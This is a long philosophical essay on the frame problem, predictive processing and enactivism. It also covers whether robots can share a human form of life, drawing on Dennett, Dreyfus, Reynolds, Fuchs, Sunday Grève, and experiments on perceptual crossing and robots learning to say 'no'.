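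In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagines a machine that has to select the relevant facts before a deadline. A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knew the bomb was on the wagon too, but hadn't worked out that pulling the wagon would move the bomb as well.

Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The next model, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore, until the bomb goes off.

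John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who coined the term "frame problem", used it for a narrower problem. In a system built on logic, a programmer has to state what each action leaves unchanged, for example that a blue block stays blue when somebody moves it. With 1,000 facts about a living room and 100 types of action, she might need close to 100,000 such statements. She could avoid most of them by having the robot assume that an action changes only what its description mentions. R1 failed because it assumed something like this, and its plan's description mentioned the battery but not the bomb.

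Dennett took the frame problem as seriously as Dreyfus did, but drew a different lesson from it. People make midnight snacks without first considering whether opening the fridge will cause a nuclear explosion, and something in their brains must make this possible. He therefore called the frame problem everyone's problem, and credited AI researchers with discovering it. Dreyfus would say that a hungry person is already in a situation where bread and mayonnaise stand out. Dennett thought that descriptions like this leave out the mechanism, and compared philosophers who stop there to someone who explains how a magician saws a lady in half by saying that the magician only appears to do it.

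Reynolds (2024), in *Framing the predictive mind*, reports that Dreyfus thought Rodney Brooks's robots sidestepped the frame problem more than they solved it. The robots might seem to avoid R1D1's fate because they don't deduce anything, but Dreyfus wrote that they "respond only to fixed isolable features of the environment" and do not learn. A robot of this kind might always turn away from walls. It doesn't have to work out whether a wall is relevant, because its designer has already decided that, but it also can't discover that a wall is good to hide behind during hide-and-seek.

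### Working out context and meaning together

In his fourth step, Dreyfus assumes that a program has to settle the context before it can interpret the facts. He thought digital computers forced programmers to work in this order, whereas people interpret the words and the situation together, using each to understand the other. But a probabilistic program can assess the context and the interpretation of the facts at the same time.

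Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program considers two settings for Bar-Hillel's sentence, a nursery and an office, and starts out thinking them equally likely. In a nursery, it expects "pen" to mean a playpen half the time, and in an office 2 per cent of the time. It gives a probability of 0.1 to somebody's saying that a box is in a given playpen, and 0.0001 to their saying this of a writing pen. It can then score every combination:

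| Setting | Meaning of "pen" | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursery | Playpen | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Nursery | Writing pen | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.0001 | 0.000025 |
| Office | Playpen | 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Office | Writing pen | 0.5 × 0.98 × 0.0001 | 0.000049 |

The scores add up to 0.026074. The two playpen rows make up more than 99 per cent of this total, and the two nursery rows 96 per cent. The program has inferred both what the word means and where the speaker probably is, without being given either.

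The circle between facts and contexts is therefore not always vicious, but the programmer supplied the two settings and the two meanings. In the Bond film, the program would give a wrong answer with high confidence because spy films aren't on its list. She could add more possibilities, but they multiply quickly, and 30 yes-or-no features allow more than a billion combinations.

Dennett also argued that accurate probabilities wouldn't be enough. Suppose R1D1 knew the exact probability of every effect of its actions. It would know that the wagon's wheels would make a noise with probability 0.7864, that there would almost certainly be no live elephants in the room, and that the bomb would stay on the wagon with probability 0.997. It would still have to find the fact about the bomb among all the others before the bomb exploded.

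### Reynolds's case against predictive processing

Jack Reynolds revives Dreyfus's argument and directs it at predictive processing. He accepts that brains make predictions but objects to the stronger view that minimising prediction error explains all of cognition. If it did, he reasons, machines should think better than we do, because they are better at computing with probabilities. In his view, machines built on the theory had not yet matched people's flexibility. He also argues that the theory has trouble explaining three things.

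The background includes the body's sense of "here" and "now". A body makes some things near and others out of reach, and an animal can grasp that a predator across a river is less of a threat than its distance suggests. Jakob Hohwy, a leading defender of predictive processing, writes that a system that minimises error needs access only to its model and its sensory input. Reynolds answers that the robot R1 had both and still failed. He thinks a flexible agent must also distinguish what it causes from what merely happens to it, since a crab that couldn't do this might treat its own claws as a danger.

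R1 is a poor example because it had information about the bomb's location but failed to infer where the bomb would go. The crab is a better example, but a formally specified system may be able to do what the crab does. Safron and colleagues summarise experiments in which Garner and Egbert used artificial evolution to produce simple simulated agents that coped with sensations they had caused themselves. Some of the agents moved so as to avoid these sensations or make use of them, rather than predicting them and filtering them out. This supports the learning claim, but not the view that all cognition is prediction.

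Reynolds next raises a difficulty about skills. Some theorists of active inference describe a habit as a response that ignores context, whereas Dreyfus thought habits made flexible behaviour possible. Chess masters still play well when they have to move very quickly while doing another task, so they probably don't reason their way to each move. Similarly, a host who has poured tea for years allows for a guest's shaky hand without thinking about it. Reynolds doubts that theorists can capture this by having an agent choose among general policies such as "pour" and "wait", because the host has to pour at a particular angle into a moving cup.

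This objection works against models that have only general policies. It is weaker against a network that turns camera images directly into motor commands, since each sequence of commands is a particular movement.

Reynolds presses hardest on how new hypotheses are invented. In one of Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes notices a ventilation shaft and realises that the killer might be a snake. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called this kind of inference abduction. Bayes' rule redistributes belief among hypotheses that somebody already has. If the snake isn't among Holmes's hypotheses, its probability is 0, and multiplying 0 by any amount of evidence still gives 0. Hohwy, Karl Friston and others often treat abduction as a kind of Bayesian inference. Reynolds replies that they haven't shown this, and that some epistemologists think the two conflict.

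Bayesians can partly answer this by reserving some probability for "something else". In one standard model, the chance that the next observation belongs to a new category is α/(*n* + α), where *n* is the number of observations so far and the modeller chooses α. If α is 1, the chance after nine observations is one in ten. Safron and colleagues describe a system that Van de Maele and colleagues built on a similar idea. It has a separate small network for each kind of object, and the networks vote on what the robot is looking at. If no network fits the object well enough, the system creates a new one.

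A system like this can detect when something is unfamiliar, but Holmes had to combine what he knew about snakes, ropes and shafts before he had seen any snake. Large learned models can suggest explanations of that kind, so at least some formal systems can do this. But nobody has shown that they do it by applying Bayes' rule, and Reynolds asks predictive-processing theorists to show how their theory accounts for this kind of reasoning.

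### Whether relevance is precision

One of the three replies Reynolds considers is that predictive processing is a tool to use alongside others. Andy Clark sometimes writes in this spirit, and has suggested that enactivists might fill in details that the mathematics leaves out. Clark has also said that choosing an action in light of a large body of knowledge is no harder with the resources of predictive processing than with traditional ones. Reynolds points out that this is much weaker than saying the theory makes the choice easier. It also gives up the claim that minimising prediction error is the only principle of cognition.

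Another reply is that the organism is itself the model. A fish's shape suits it to moving through water, whatever its brain is doing, so its body can be said to embody an expectation of water. On this view, evolution and the animal's history determine which possibilities it has to consider. Reynolds agrees with much of this, but he thinks it concedes his point, because the living body then does what the theory was supposed to explain by calculation. Describing all the expectations built into even one animal would also be an enormous task. He notes that Kiverstein and colleagues, who defend a view of this kind, accept that in most active-inference models somebody has specified the range of options in advance.

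The most direct reply is that relevance is precision, the weight an agent gives to a prediction or signal. Brett Andersen, Mark Miller and John Vervaeke argued for this in 2022. As Reynolds reports their view, an agent finds something relevant when it gives it high precision, and irrelevant when the precision is low. They combine predictive processing with relevance realisation, a theory on which an organism has to keep balancing competing demands. The basic trade-off is between efficiency and resilience, and three others derive from it: exploiting what one already knows or exploring, specialising or generalising, and focusing or diversifying. Feelings help to set these weights.

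In the cold room, the robot might turn up the heating twice and find that the visitor still looks uncomfortable. Its errors would then be falling more slowly than it expected, which a person would find frustrating. It would therefore give less weight to its belief that the temperature is the problem, and start exploring other possibilities, such as the draught or the conversation. It needs no rule about visitors to decide when to switch, so the proposal avoids Dreyfus's regress of rules.

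Precision does explain how an unreliable thermometer can be irrelevant. But Reynolds thinks identifying relevance with precision begs the question. The robot should trust the thermometer less when somebody opens the fridge next to it, and we want to know how the robot picks out that event from everything else happening in the kitchen. If the answer is only that precision changes, precision has become what Reynolds calls a "magic modulator". The trade-offs don't explain relevance either, because they may favour exploring without determining which of many things the robot should explore.

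There is also a simpler reason to think relevance and precision are different. The clock on the mantelpiece may be extremely precise and have nothing to do with whether the visitor is cold, whereas her faint sniff is an unreliable signal that matters a good deal. A defender could say that only a signal's precision *about her comfort* counts. That is a better definition, but it requires the robot's model to already include her comfort and some connection between comfort and sniffing.

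Reynolds says we should remain agnostic about whether predictive processing solves the frame problem until someone uses it to build a machine with flexible general intelligence. Robots have become much more flexible since he wrote. But π0.7 and similar models learn from data without the explicit precision-weighting that Andersen and his co-authors describe, so their success supports the learning claim more than it supports predictive processing as a theory of the mind.

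### Sufficiency in a small maze

Dreyfus's opponents and most predictive-processing theorists give the agent an inner description of the world. In *An enactivist-inspired mathematical model of cognition* (2022), Vadim Weinstein, Basak Sakcak and Steven LaValle try to model cognition without one. According to Safron and colleagues, the three treat nervous systems, bodies and environments as inseparable parts of a larger whole, and don't attribute symbols with content to the agent.

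Their basic tool is the transition system, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a specification of which state follows when the agent acts. In a companion paper, *The Limits of Learning and Planning* (2022), the robot's brain is one transition system and the rest of the world, including the robot's body, is another. The two are coupled, but the robot doesn't start with a model of the world. The aim is to find the weakest sensing, movement and computation sufficient for a given set of tasks.

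"Sufficiency" is a condition on how one groups states together. Suppose we give every state a label, and several states may share one. The labelling is sufficient if states with the same label always lead, under the same action, to states that also share a label. Writing σ(*x*) for the label of state *x*, and *f*(*x*, *u*) for the state that follows when the agent performs action *u* in *x*, the condition is:

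if σ(*x*) = σ(*y*), then σ(*f*(*x*, *u*)) = σ(*f*(*y*, *u*)) for every action *u*

Anyone who knows the current label and the next action can then work out the next label without knowing anything else about the state.

In an invented example, a robot moves through a maze of five cells in a row: Far Left, Near Left, Charger, Near Right and Far Right. It has two actions. "In" moves it one cell towards the charger, and "out" moves it one cell away or, at either end, leaves it where it is. Once it reaches the charger, it stays there for the night.

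Suppose we care only about whether the robot is charging, so we begin with two labels, "charging" and "not charging". These aren't enough, because Near Left and Far Left are both "not charging", but moving in brings the robot to the charger only from Near Left. So we split "not charging" into "one cell away" and "two cells away". Now every pair of cells with the same label passes the test, so three labels are enough, and the robot can ignore whether it is on the left or the right.

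If we care instead about a blanket in the Far Left cell, the same procedure gives different results:

| What we care about at the start | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Is the robot at the charger? | 3: at the charger; one cell away; two cells away |
| Is the robot at the blanket? | 3: at the blanket; one cell away; anywhere else |
| Both | 5: one for each cell |

"Anywhere else" includes the charger and the whole right side, because a robot there can't reach the blanket before morning.

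This partly answers Dreyfus. The example contains no rule that left and right are irrelevant to charging. Their irrelevance follows from what we cared about and how the robot's actions change its position. But somebody had to care about the charger or the blanket first, and the mathematics works equally well for either. We also knew every cell and every move, which nobody could list for a living room.

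Sufficiency therefore supports the learning claim more than the others. Engineers can use it to specify precisely what a robot needs to have learned, and the robot can learn this without a map. Sufficiency doesn't explain why anything should matter to the robot. An enactivist could accept the whole framework and say that a living body supplies the starting labels.

### Shared protentions

People in a living room also anticipate one another. In *Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference* (2024), Mahault Albarracin and colleagues try to formalise this, starting from Husserl's account of time. Someone listening to a tune still has the last few notes in mind (Husserl called this retention) and already anticipates the next ones (protention). If the pianist stops one note early, the listener is surprised, even if she had never thought about how the tune would end.

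Albarracin and colleagues connect protentions with the predictions of a generative model, and explain shared goals as protentions that several agents share. For example, two people carrying a sofa downstairs each anticipate their own next step, the other person's next step, and how the sofa will move. Albarracin and colleagues describe how these partial views fit together using sheaf theory, a branch of mathematics about when local information combines into a consistent whole.

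An invented case shows why this isn't trivial. Three people in the cold room each expect exactly one of two things to happen: the host expects someone to shut the window or turn on the heating, the visitor expects heating or tea, and the host's brother expects tea or a shut window. All three give each event a 50 per cent chance, so they agree about every event taken separately. But their expectations can't all be met. If someone shuts the window, the host's expectation rules out heating, so the visitor's requires tea, but the brother's rules it out. If nobody shuts the window, the host's expectation requires heating, so the visitor's rules out tea, but the brother's requires it.

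Sharing expectations therefore takes more than agreeing about each thing separately, and a formal model can state exactly what else it takes. This improves on saying that two agents share a background if they predict each other. But the proposal is theoretical and includes no test on robots. It also assumes that the agents' models overlap. The host and the visitor can compare expectations about the window only if both have the window in their models, and much of the dispute over robots is about whether a robot's variable for "window" has the same significance as a person's.

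Dreyfus would have objected that anticipation isn't a matter of probabilities. He described reaching for a glass of water and getting milk by mistake. He said that with the first sip, one tastes neither water nor milk, and wants to spit it out. Dreyfus took this to show that our expectations are partly indeterminate, whereas a computer could only test one definite hypothesis after another on fixed data. A predictive-processing theorist can explain the experience fairly well. A very precise expectation of water would produce a large error when milk arrived, and for a moment no alternative would have much support. On this point, the formal account seems to do about as well as Dreyfus's description, which it is meant to replace.

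### When a history changes the variables

Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer raise a more fundamental objection in *Laying down a forking path* (2022). They argue that enactivism is in tension with the free-energy principle, which generalises predictive processing. In the version they criticise, a theorist describes an agent by a fixed set of variables and assumes that it tends towards a steady state, in which the probability of finding it in any condition no longer changes. But they say that living agents can change which variables and constraints matter, and even the laws that govern their behaviour, and that what an agent can become depends on the path it has taken.

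Suppose a model of the cold room has three yes-or-no variables: whether the window is open, whether the heating is on, and whether the visitor has a blanket. This gives eight possible states. Over several winters, the host and the visitor develop a running joke in which "It's cold in here" means that it's time to send his tedious brother home. The remark is now about the brother, whom none of the eight states includes. Adding a variable for him would give 16 states, but the probabilities of the eight states don't determine those of the 16, and nothing in the old model indicated that the brother should be added.

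Safron and colleagues report a related complaint, that free-energy models lack the "interactional asymmetry" of living agents. The visitor and the room affect each other, but only the visitor regulates how they do so. Free-energy theorists usually separate an agent from its surroundings by a statistical boundary called a Markov blanket, whose definition treats both sides alike. Kiverstein and colleagues accept that such challenges need answers, but don't think the free-energy principle and enactivism are incompatible. They think the principle needs enactivism to deal with meaning, and enactivists need the principle to build precise models.

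Modellers can also reply that a model can be allowed to grow. Van de Maele's system adds a network when it encounters an unfamiliar object, and Friston and others have reformulated the free-energy principle to describe whole paths through time, which makes it rely less on a steady state. Di Paolo and his co-authors could answer that the designer has still fixed the rule for the model's growth and chosen the space that the paths run through.

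But a fixed set of variables at one level doesn't prevent new ones from appearing at another. The number of connections in a network can stay the same throughout training while the network learns to respond to distinctions that nobody had listed. If physicists could simulate the living room atom by atom, they would never need to add a variable for the joke, and the simulated host would still fetch his brother's coat. So the objection is weak against the learning claim, but much stronger against the explanation claim. Somebody who knew only the positions of the atoms might predict exactly when the coat would appear, but she would have to learn about those winters to understand why the visitor had mentioned the cold.

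## Whether sharing needs a common form of life

Suppose the home robot had recorded all those winter evenings. It might have worked out that "It's cold in here" now means that the brother should go home, and it might predict the remark and the coat as well as the host can. Its expectations would match the host's and the brother's, but most people would still hesitate to say that the robot shared the joke.

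One reason is that the host and the visitor can change the joke. If she says the words while looking at the dog, and he laughs, the joke includes the dog from then on. If the brother falls ill, one of them will stop making the joke and the other will follow. The robot can record each change afterwards, but its expectations make no difference to what the remark means. Sharing expectations seems to require people to respond to each other, not just to have matching expectations, which two strangers can have without ever meeting.

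An engineer could try to give the robot the responsiveness it lacks by letting it take part in people's activities. Some philosophers think this would not be enough, because people can understand only creatures that live roughly as they do.

### Meaning made between people

De Jaegher and Di Paolo (2007), in *Participatory Sense-Making*, extend the enactive idea of sense-making from single organisms to social encounters. They argue that an interaction can take on a form of autonomy. Their definition of a social interaction requires at least two autonomous agents that affect each other and regulate how they do so, as people do when they speak more slowly to someone who is hard of hearing. The exchange must also form a pattern that keeps itself going, without destroying the autonomy of anyone involved. Two people who keep stepping the same way in a corridor meet these conditions. If one of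 them lifted the other out of the way, they would no longer be interacting socially in this sense.

Through participatory sense-making, two people can reach meanings that neither could have reached alone. For example, neither the host nor the visitor had the joke about the brother in mind when she first complained of the cold.

Fantasia, Brinck and Balkenius, in *Making Sense with Social Robots*, apply the idea to a robot helping an elderly woman across a busy road. She leans on its arm and can take only small steps, and a car is approaching fast. The robot might lean forward to judge the car's speed and see whether the driver has noticed them, while the driver tries to tell whether they mean to cross. The outcome depends on the robot, the woman and the driver, so Fantasia and colleagues want designers to study whole exchanges, including misunderstandings and repairs, rather than the robot's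 abilities alone.

Whether the robot counts as a participant depends on what "autonomous" means. Zebrowski and McGraw (2022), in *Carving Up Participation*, report that De Jaegher and her co-authors later allowed for social interaction with robots if the robots are autonomous in the enactive sense. Whether a robot meets that condition depends on the dispute over self-maintaining bodies and habits. But a hospital delivery robot could get stuck in the corridor dance however that dispute is resolved. Experimenters can study how two agents adjust to each other without first settling what kind of thing each agent is.

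### Two people on a line

Auvray, Lenay and Stewart (2009), in *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment*, studied a minimal social encounter. Two people each used a mouse to move an avatar along an invisible line. Whenever one of them crossed something, she felt a touch that was either on or off. She could meet the other person's avatar, a fixed object, or a copy that followed the other person's avatar at a constant distance. The copy moved exactly as the avatar did, but the other person felt her touch only when she met his avatar.

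The researchers asked participants to click when they thought they had met the other person. On average, 65.9 per cent of the clicks came at the avatar, 23.0 per cent at the copy and 11.0 per cent at the fixed object.

Participants could not have told the avatar from the copy by how it moved, but the two differed in what happened after a touch. When two people crossed, both turned back to check what they had felt, so they crossed again. Someone who turned back towards the copy often found it gone, because the person it was following had felt nothing and moved on. For any single touch, participants were about as likely to click for the copy as for the avatar, so neither person could recognise the other from a touch. They clicked at the avatar nearly three times as often mainly because they kept meeting it.

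Enactivists conclude that part of the cognition took place in the interaction itself. A more cautious reading is that it all took place in each person's brain, and the interaction only determined what each person could feel. Either way, the result supports the modest claim that a responsive partner can make a difference that a perfect copy of the partner's behaviour cannot.

Tom Froese, Hiroyuki Iizuka and Takashi Ikegami used a similar set-up in *Embodied social interaction constitutes social cognition in pairs of humans* (2014). They asked pairs of people to cooperate and to report how clearly they had been aware of each other. People were more likely to identify their partner's avatar correctly when the two had regulated their contact together, and they also reported the clearest awareness of their partner's presence after such contact. But this is a correlation, and people who already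 sense a partner may interact more, so it only weakly supports the title's claim that interaction *constitutes* social cognition.

A very simple artificial partner could reproduce the main pattern. Suppose an agent moves at a constant speed and turns round shortly after every touch. Two such agents that cross will turn, meet and cross again indefinitely. If one crosses a copy, it will turn round, but the copy will carry on at the same speed, so the agent won't catch up. The rule fails with the fixed object, which the agent would keep crossing back and forth. It could avoid this by measuring how long each touch lasts. At 10 units a second, it takes 0.4 seconds to cross a fixed object 4 units wide, but 0.2 seconds to cross a partner of the same width coming the other way.

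In 2008, Ezequiel Di Paolo, Marieke Rohde and Hiroyuki Iizuka used artificial evolution to produce simulated agents for this task. Much like people, the agents found each other and did not stay with the copies, though they had more trouble with fixed objects. This kind of mutual responsiveness evidently does not require a metabolism or any knowledge of people.

It also requires hardly any background, because there is nothing on the line to misunderstand. These agents respond to each other, but they have nothing to talk about. The robot that recorded the winter evenings did have a background, but it made no difference to the conversation. To share a joke with people, a robot would need to have a background and also respond to them in ways that affect the conversation.

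### Teaching a robot to refuse

Frank Förster and his colleagues at the University of Hertfordshire came closer to combining the two. In the experiments they report in *Robots Learning to Say "No"* (2019), people taught words to iCub, a humanoid robot the size of a small child. "No" is among the first words children use, but it doesn't name anything a teacher can point to, so methods like the naming game, in which both players look at the same object, don't cover it.

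The researchers simulated likes and dislikes in the robot with a variable that was positive, negative or neutral for each object on the table. The robot smiled and reached for objects it "liked", and frowned and turned away from those it "disliked". The participants were supposed to teach it the names of shapes, and nobody told them to teach it "no". Between sessions, the software picked out words the participants had stressed and stored them with what the robot had been sensing and doing at the time, including whether it "liked" the object. In later sessions, the robot spoke words whose stored circumstances resembled its current ones.

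In the rejection condition, when the robot frowned at a box, people tended to put its reaction into words, much as parents do: "No, you don't like that one." They stressed the "no", so the software picked it up and stored it with the robot's negative state. The robot could then say "no" when somebody offered it something it disliked.

In the prohibition condition, the researchers also told participants that some objects were forbidden and that they should stop the robot from touching them, if necessary by pushing its arm away. Children often hear "no" when they reach for things, and the robot likewise reaches for what it likes. A learner that simply links a word to its state at that moment may therefore link "no" with wanting something. Förster and his colleagues found both sources of the word plausible, but concluded that the timing of prohibitions raised doubts about whether simple association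 could explain this kind of learning.

The robot's likes and dislikes gave the software an inner state to store with the word and gave people a reason to say it. In an earlier experiment by the same group, the robot had no such preferences, and people used far fewer negative words. The robot in the newer experiments influenced its own lessons, unlike the arm that learned sentences such as "put green on blue".

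The robot's dislike was only a variable, like the thirst input that Froese and Ziemke discussed. Yet its "no" functioned partly as the word ordinarily does, since a person could take it as a refusal and offer something else. According to an earlier report on the rejection condition, listeners could work out what an ambiguous "no" meant only if it came at the right moment. The meaning depended on the teacher, the robot's frown, and what the teacher and robot had just been doing.

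The robot learned to refuse, but not to hold anyone else to a rule. Nothing in its software would have made it object if a participant had picked up a forbidden box. By contrast, a toddler who has often heard "no" will sometimes say it to her father when he reaches for the biscuits.

### The argument from a shared life

The psychiatrist and philosopher Thomas Fuchs would deny that anyone understood the iCub's refusals, because in his view the robot did not really refuse anything. *Understanding Sophia?* (Fuchs, 2022) is named after a humanoid robot that makes eye contact and jokes about the English weather. Fuchs argues that when Sophia says something makes it happy, we should treat its words as hollow, like a parrot's.

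Fuchs distinguishes understanding something, such as an instruction manual, from understanding someone. Understanding someone means taking her words and gestures as expressing what she feels and intends. It also involves recognising that she is addressing you and is aware of you as a person who can understand her. If a friend asks for a hammer, handing it over is normally a good sign that you understood, but Fuchs thinks understanding itself includes a feeling of familiarity with the words and the situation. If so, a system without feelings can respond correctly without understanding anything.

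He then asks how we know that other people have feelings. In his view, we take this for granted because we share a life with them, rather than inferring it from their behaviour. We were all born and grew up, we need air, food and warmth, we sleep and wake, and we will die. Fuchs calls this common life conviviality, and holds that people interpret everything others say against it. When the visitor says that she is cold, her host understands her as someone who has been cold too.

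Fuchs thinks that robots don't belong to this common life and that no future robot could join it. Like the life-based enactivists, he argues that feeling depends on a body that maintains itself. If people somehow set up the conditions for a new organism to form itself, he would not call the result artificial.

Some of his evidence is out of date, because language models now easily answer questions that AI systems of the time could not, such as where Peter's nose is when Peter is in New York. But he thought enough training might one day produce this ability, and said it would show only a better simulation.

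His claim about how we regard other people is plausible, but it can't show that robots lack feelings. Someone who has only talked to living speakers will assume that the next one is alive, and could be wrong. To show that robots lack feelings, Fuchs needs his other claim, that only a self-maintaining body can feel. If that claim is true, a robot has no experience to share, however closely its life resembles ours. If it is false, a robot without a childhood or a need for food might have experiences that we find very hard to imagine. Fuchs considers such "experiencing systems of a different kind" and rejects them for biological reasons, so conviviality adds little to the case against robot feelings.

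The idea of a common form of life helps explain why understanding has degrees. Fuchs extends conviviality to animals whose expressions are sufficiently like ours, so he doesn't require an identical life. A person born unable to feel pain lacks part of the ordinary background about injuries but understands most of what her friends say. Similarly, a home robot might share much of its owner's background about hammers and stairs but very little about bereavement.

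### A machine with a human history

In *Artificial Forms of Life*, Sunday Grève (2023) responds to Fuchs by name. He agrees that having a mind like a human being's requires sharing the human form of life, but argues, based on Wittgenstein, that this does not require being alive.

Sunday Grève reads a form of life as a pattern of activity that unfolds over time. When somebody points at a blue vase, whether she is pointing at its colour or its shape depends less on what happens in her at that moment than on what comes before and after. Wittgenstein made the same point about hope. If a man is hoping that a friend will bring him money, a single minute cut out of his life would not contain any hope on its own. Philosophers find such patterns by looking at living people, but Sunday Grève argues that something that isn't alive might exhibit them too.

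To show that a machine could do this, he imagines an alternative history in which humanoid robots have always lived among people in about equal numbers. Their bodies simulate human ones almost perfectly, including circulation, digestion and reproduction, and the two groups have mixed at every level of society. Nobody discovers for thousands of years that half the population has silicon in place of a brain.

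Sunday Grève thinks that neither group would then have a good reason to decide that the other had never been intelligent or conscious, because their words for mental states developed to describe whatever both groups had in common. He argues that our own words developed similarly, since people talked about pain and hope long before they knew what brains did, and concludes that our words would apply to such robots too. He also imagines a close friend's head popping open at dinner and revealing wires, while the friend calmly explains the situation. He thinks few people would conclude that their friend had never felt anything.

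Sunday Grève attributes much of the resistance to this conclusion to an emotional bias towards one's own kind, which he compares to sexism and racism. He admits that a biased belief may still be true, so the charge of bias does not count against Fuchs's reasons. He also concedes that his argument mainly concerns our concept of a mind, and that we might discover that a mind like ours requires life. This is why he sometimes says only that machines can "probably" meet the requirements.

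### Where the two arguments part

| Claim | Fuchs | Sunday Grève |
|---|---|---|
| A mind like ours requires sharing the human form of life | Yes | Yes |
| We normally see other people as sharing it, without inferring this | Yes | Yes |
| Only a living thing can share it | Yes | No |
| A machine could be alive | No | Leaves this open |
| A machine could share it | No | Yes |

The main disagreement is in the third row. Fuchs thinks people share a form of life because they are alive in the same way, while Sunday Grève thinks it is because their activities form the same pattern.

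The alternative history supports Sunday Grève only if mental words work differently from words like "jade" and "gold". For centuries, people used "jade" for what turned out to be two different minerals, and they kept calling both jade after the discovery. Iron pyrites looks like gold, but nobody concluded that it was another kind of gold. The robots in the alternative history resemble the second jade mineral, because people had applied mental words to them from the start, while a new robot in our history would be more like a piece of pyrites. Our ancestors' ignorance of the brain doesn't remove this difference, since people also talked about gold long before they knew anything about atoms.

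Sunday Grève could reply that "pain" isn't like "gold". Following Wittgenstein, he says that children learn "pain" when they hurt themselves and cry, and adults give them something to say instead. If public behaviour fixes the word's meaning, what is inside the head matters less. But a child who learns "gold" from her mother's ring also learns it from something anyone can see. How people learn a word doesn't settle whether it refers to the visible signs or to something behind them.

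The robots in his story are also biological in many ways. If their digestion supplies the material from which they grow, there seems to be little reason to call it a simulation. He even suggests that their bodies might be the same as ours except for the central nervous system. Most of such a body would be alive by Fuchs's standards, so the dispute would only be about whether its silicon brain could feel.

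On both accounts, a household robot doesn't share the human form of life. To share it, Sunday Grève thinks a machine would have to sweat, get drunk and go through puberty, and he finds it hard to believe that anyone would want to build one. He expects actual care robots to have artificial forms of life that resemble ours but aren't the same.

Sunday Grève also holds that no known animal shares any part of the human form of life. A dog's fear resembles human fear, but he denies that the dog has an imperfect version of the human emotion. Yet a dog and its owner share expectations about walks and dinner, and each adjusts to the other. If he is right, sharing some expectations can't require sharing the human form of life. A robot might share a household routine with people while being at least as different from them as a dog is.

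### Treating something as a person

People sometimes suggest that a robot's nature matters less than how we respond to it. Wittgenstein seems to offer some support for this view. He wrote of a friend, "My attitude towards him is an attitude towards a soul," and added that he was not of the *opinion* that his friend had a soul.

Säätelä, in *Human Beings and Automatons*, distinguishes attitudes from opinions. Someone can change an opinion and otherwise stay the same. An attitude shows in how a person reacts, such as wincing when a friend cuts his hand, and it comes before any opinion about what the friend is. We don't first observe movements and then conclude that somebody is in pain. Even if physiology lessons taught us that human bodies were automatons, we would go on treating our friends as before.

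The visitor might come to have such an attitude towards the home robot without deciding to. But Säätelä denies that the attitude turns something into a person. We react differently to a fly and a stone, but our reaction isn't what makes the fly alive. On this reading, Wittgenstein was describing what it is to have the concept of a person.

Wittgenstein also imagined a tribe that regarded its slaves as automatons, although they behaved and talked like their masters. If a slave screamed in agony, the masters were no more disturbed than if a ceiling had fallen on a printing press. Säätelä thinks it would be out of place to say the masters had a fact wrong, because they lack a whole network of human relationships. This seems too generous, because they also believe that a man in agony feels nothing. If people can fail to treat a participant as one, they can presumably also treat something as a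 participant when it isn't.

The philosopher Johanna Seibt and her colleagues think that much of what people do with robots is wrongly described as treating them as human. Zebrowski and McGraw report that Seibt's group coined the word "sociomorphing" for directly perceiving the social capacities that a non-human really has, whereas anthropomorphism projects human capacities onto it. In their example, a person can undress in front of a dog without shame. The person treats the dog as a companion, but not as a human who would be embarrassed, and adjusts to what the dog can notice, usually without thinking.

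The idea suits interactions between two sides with different abilities. Zebrowski has a dog that steals things and brings them into view so that somebody will chase her. The angrier Zebrowski gets, the more the dog seems to enjoy it. They are playing together, although Zebrowski never wanted to, and neither needs to think the other is the same kind of creature as herself. Similarly, a visitor who learns to pause before speaking to the robot, because it otherwise misses the first word, is adjusting to a real feature of the robot.

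But we can't use the concept of sociomorphing to determine which capacities a robot has. By definition, people are sociomorphing only when they perceive a capacity the robot really has. If the visitor apologises to the robot for hurting its feelings, she may be perceiving a capacity or projecting one, however sincere she is, and somebody has to examine the robot to find out which. Zebrowski and McGraw themselves say that, with present robots, meaning-making is largely one-sided.

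### Why people see someone there

*‘Turing Animism’ and the Disenchantment of Social Cognition* (2026) argues that people respond so readily, even when they know better, because we read others by sensing what would make us behave as they do. If a chatbot is patient and attentive, users feel that it cares, because caring is what would make them behave that way. Evolution favoured this tendency, since mistaking a boulder for a bear is much less dangerous for a hiker than mistaking a bear for a boulder. Companies train language models on human writing and reward the responses that people like, which makes the signs of a caring person unusually strong.

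The paper describes users of the companion chatbot Replika who said it wasn't real but that they and the chatbot really loved each other. Some kept using it partly because they imagined it waiting by the phone. Fuchs reports a similar result from a study of 36,070 users of Woebot, a chatbot that offers therapy. The users knew Woebot was not a person but agreed with statements such as "I believe Woebot likes me" about as often as patients agree with such statements about human therapists.

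*‘Turing Animism’ and the Disenchantment of Social Cognition* compares these users with people in animist societies, who also attribute inner lives to animals, places and things. Such societies have customs about how to approach non-human beings and what people owe them. The paper argues that modern users have the same intuitions without the customs. Knowing how a chatbot works protects them only a little, because the intuition comes before reflection and correcting it takes continual effort.

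An explanation of this kind makes the response weak evidence that somebody is there, though it doesn't prove that nobody is, because the same tendency operates when we respond to our friends. If people feel a presence about as readily with a system that has no inner life as with one that has, the feeling can't help us tell the two apart. The participants on the line had the same problem. A touch from the copy was about as likely to make them click as a touch from a person, although the person, unlike the copy, turned back.

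### Taking part and being treated as taking part

Experiments on physical cooperation show that something can be treated as a partner without being one. Zebrowski and McGraw describe work from 2006 in which Kyle Reed and his colleagues had people move a handle to bring a mark onto a target. Some worked alone, and others shared a linked handle with a partner. The pairs were faster, even though the partners often pushed against each other and many thought the other person was getting in the way. Reed and Michael Peshkin later replaced one partner with a motor that reproduced a typical partner's forces. People believed they were working with another person, but they did not gain the speed advantage of human pairs.

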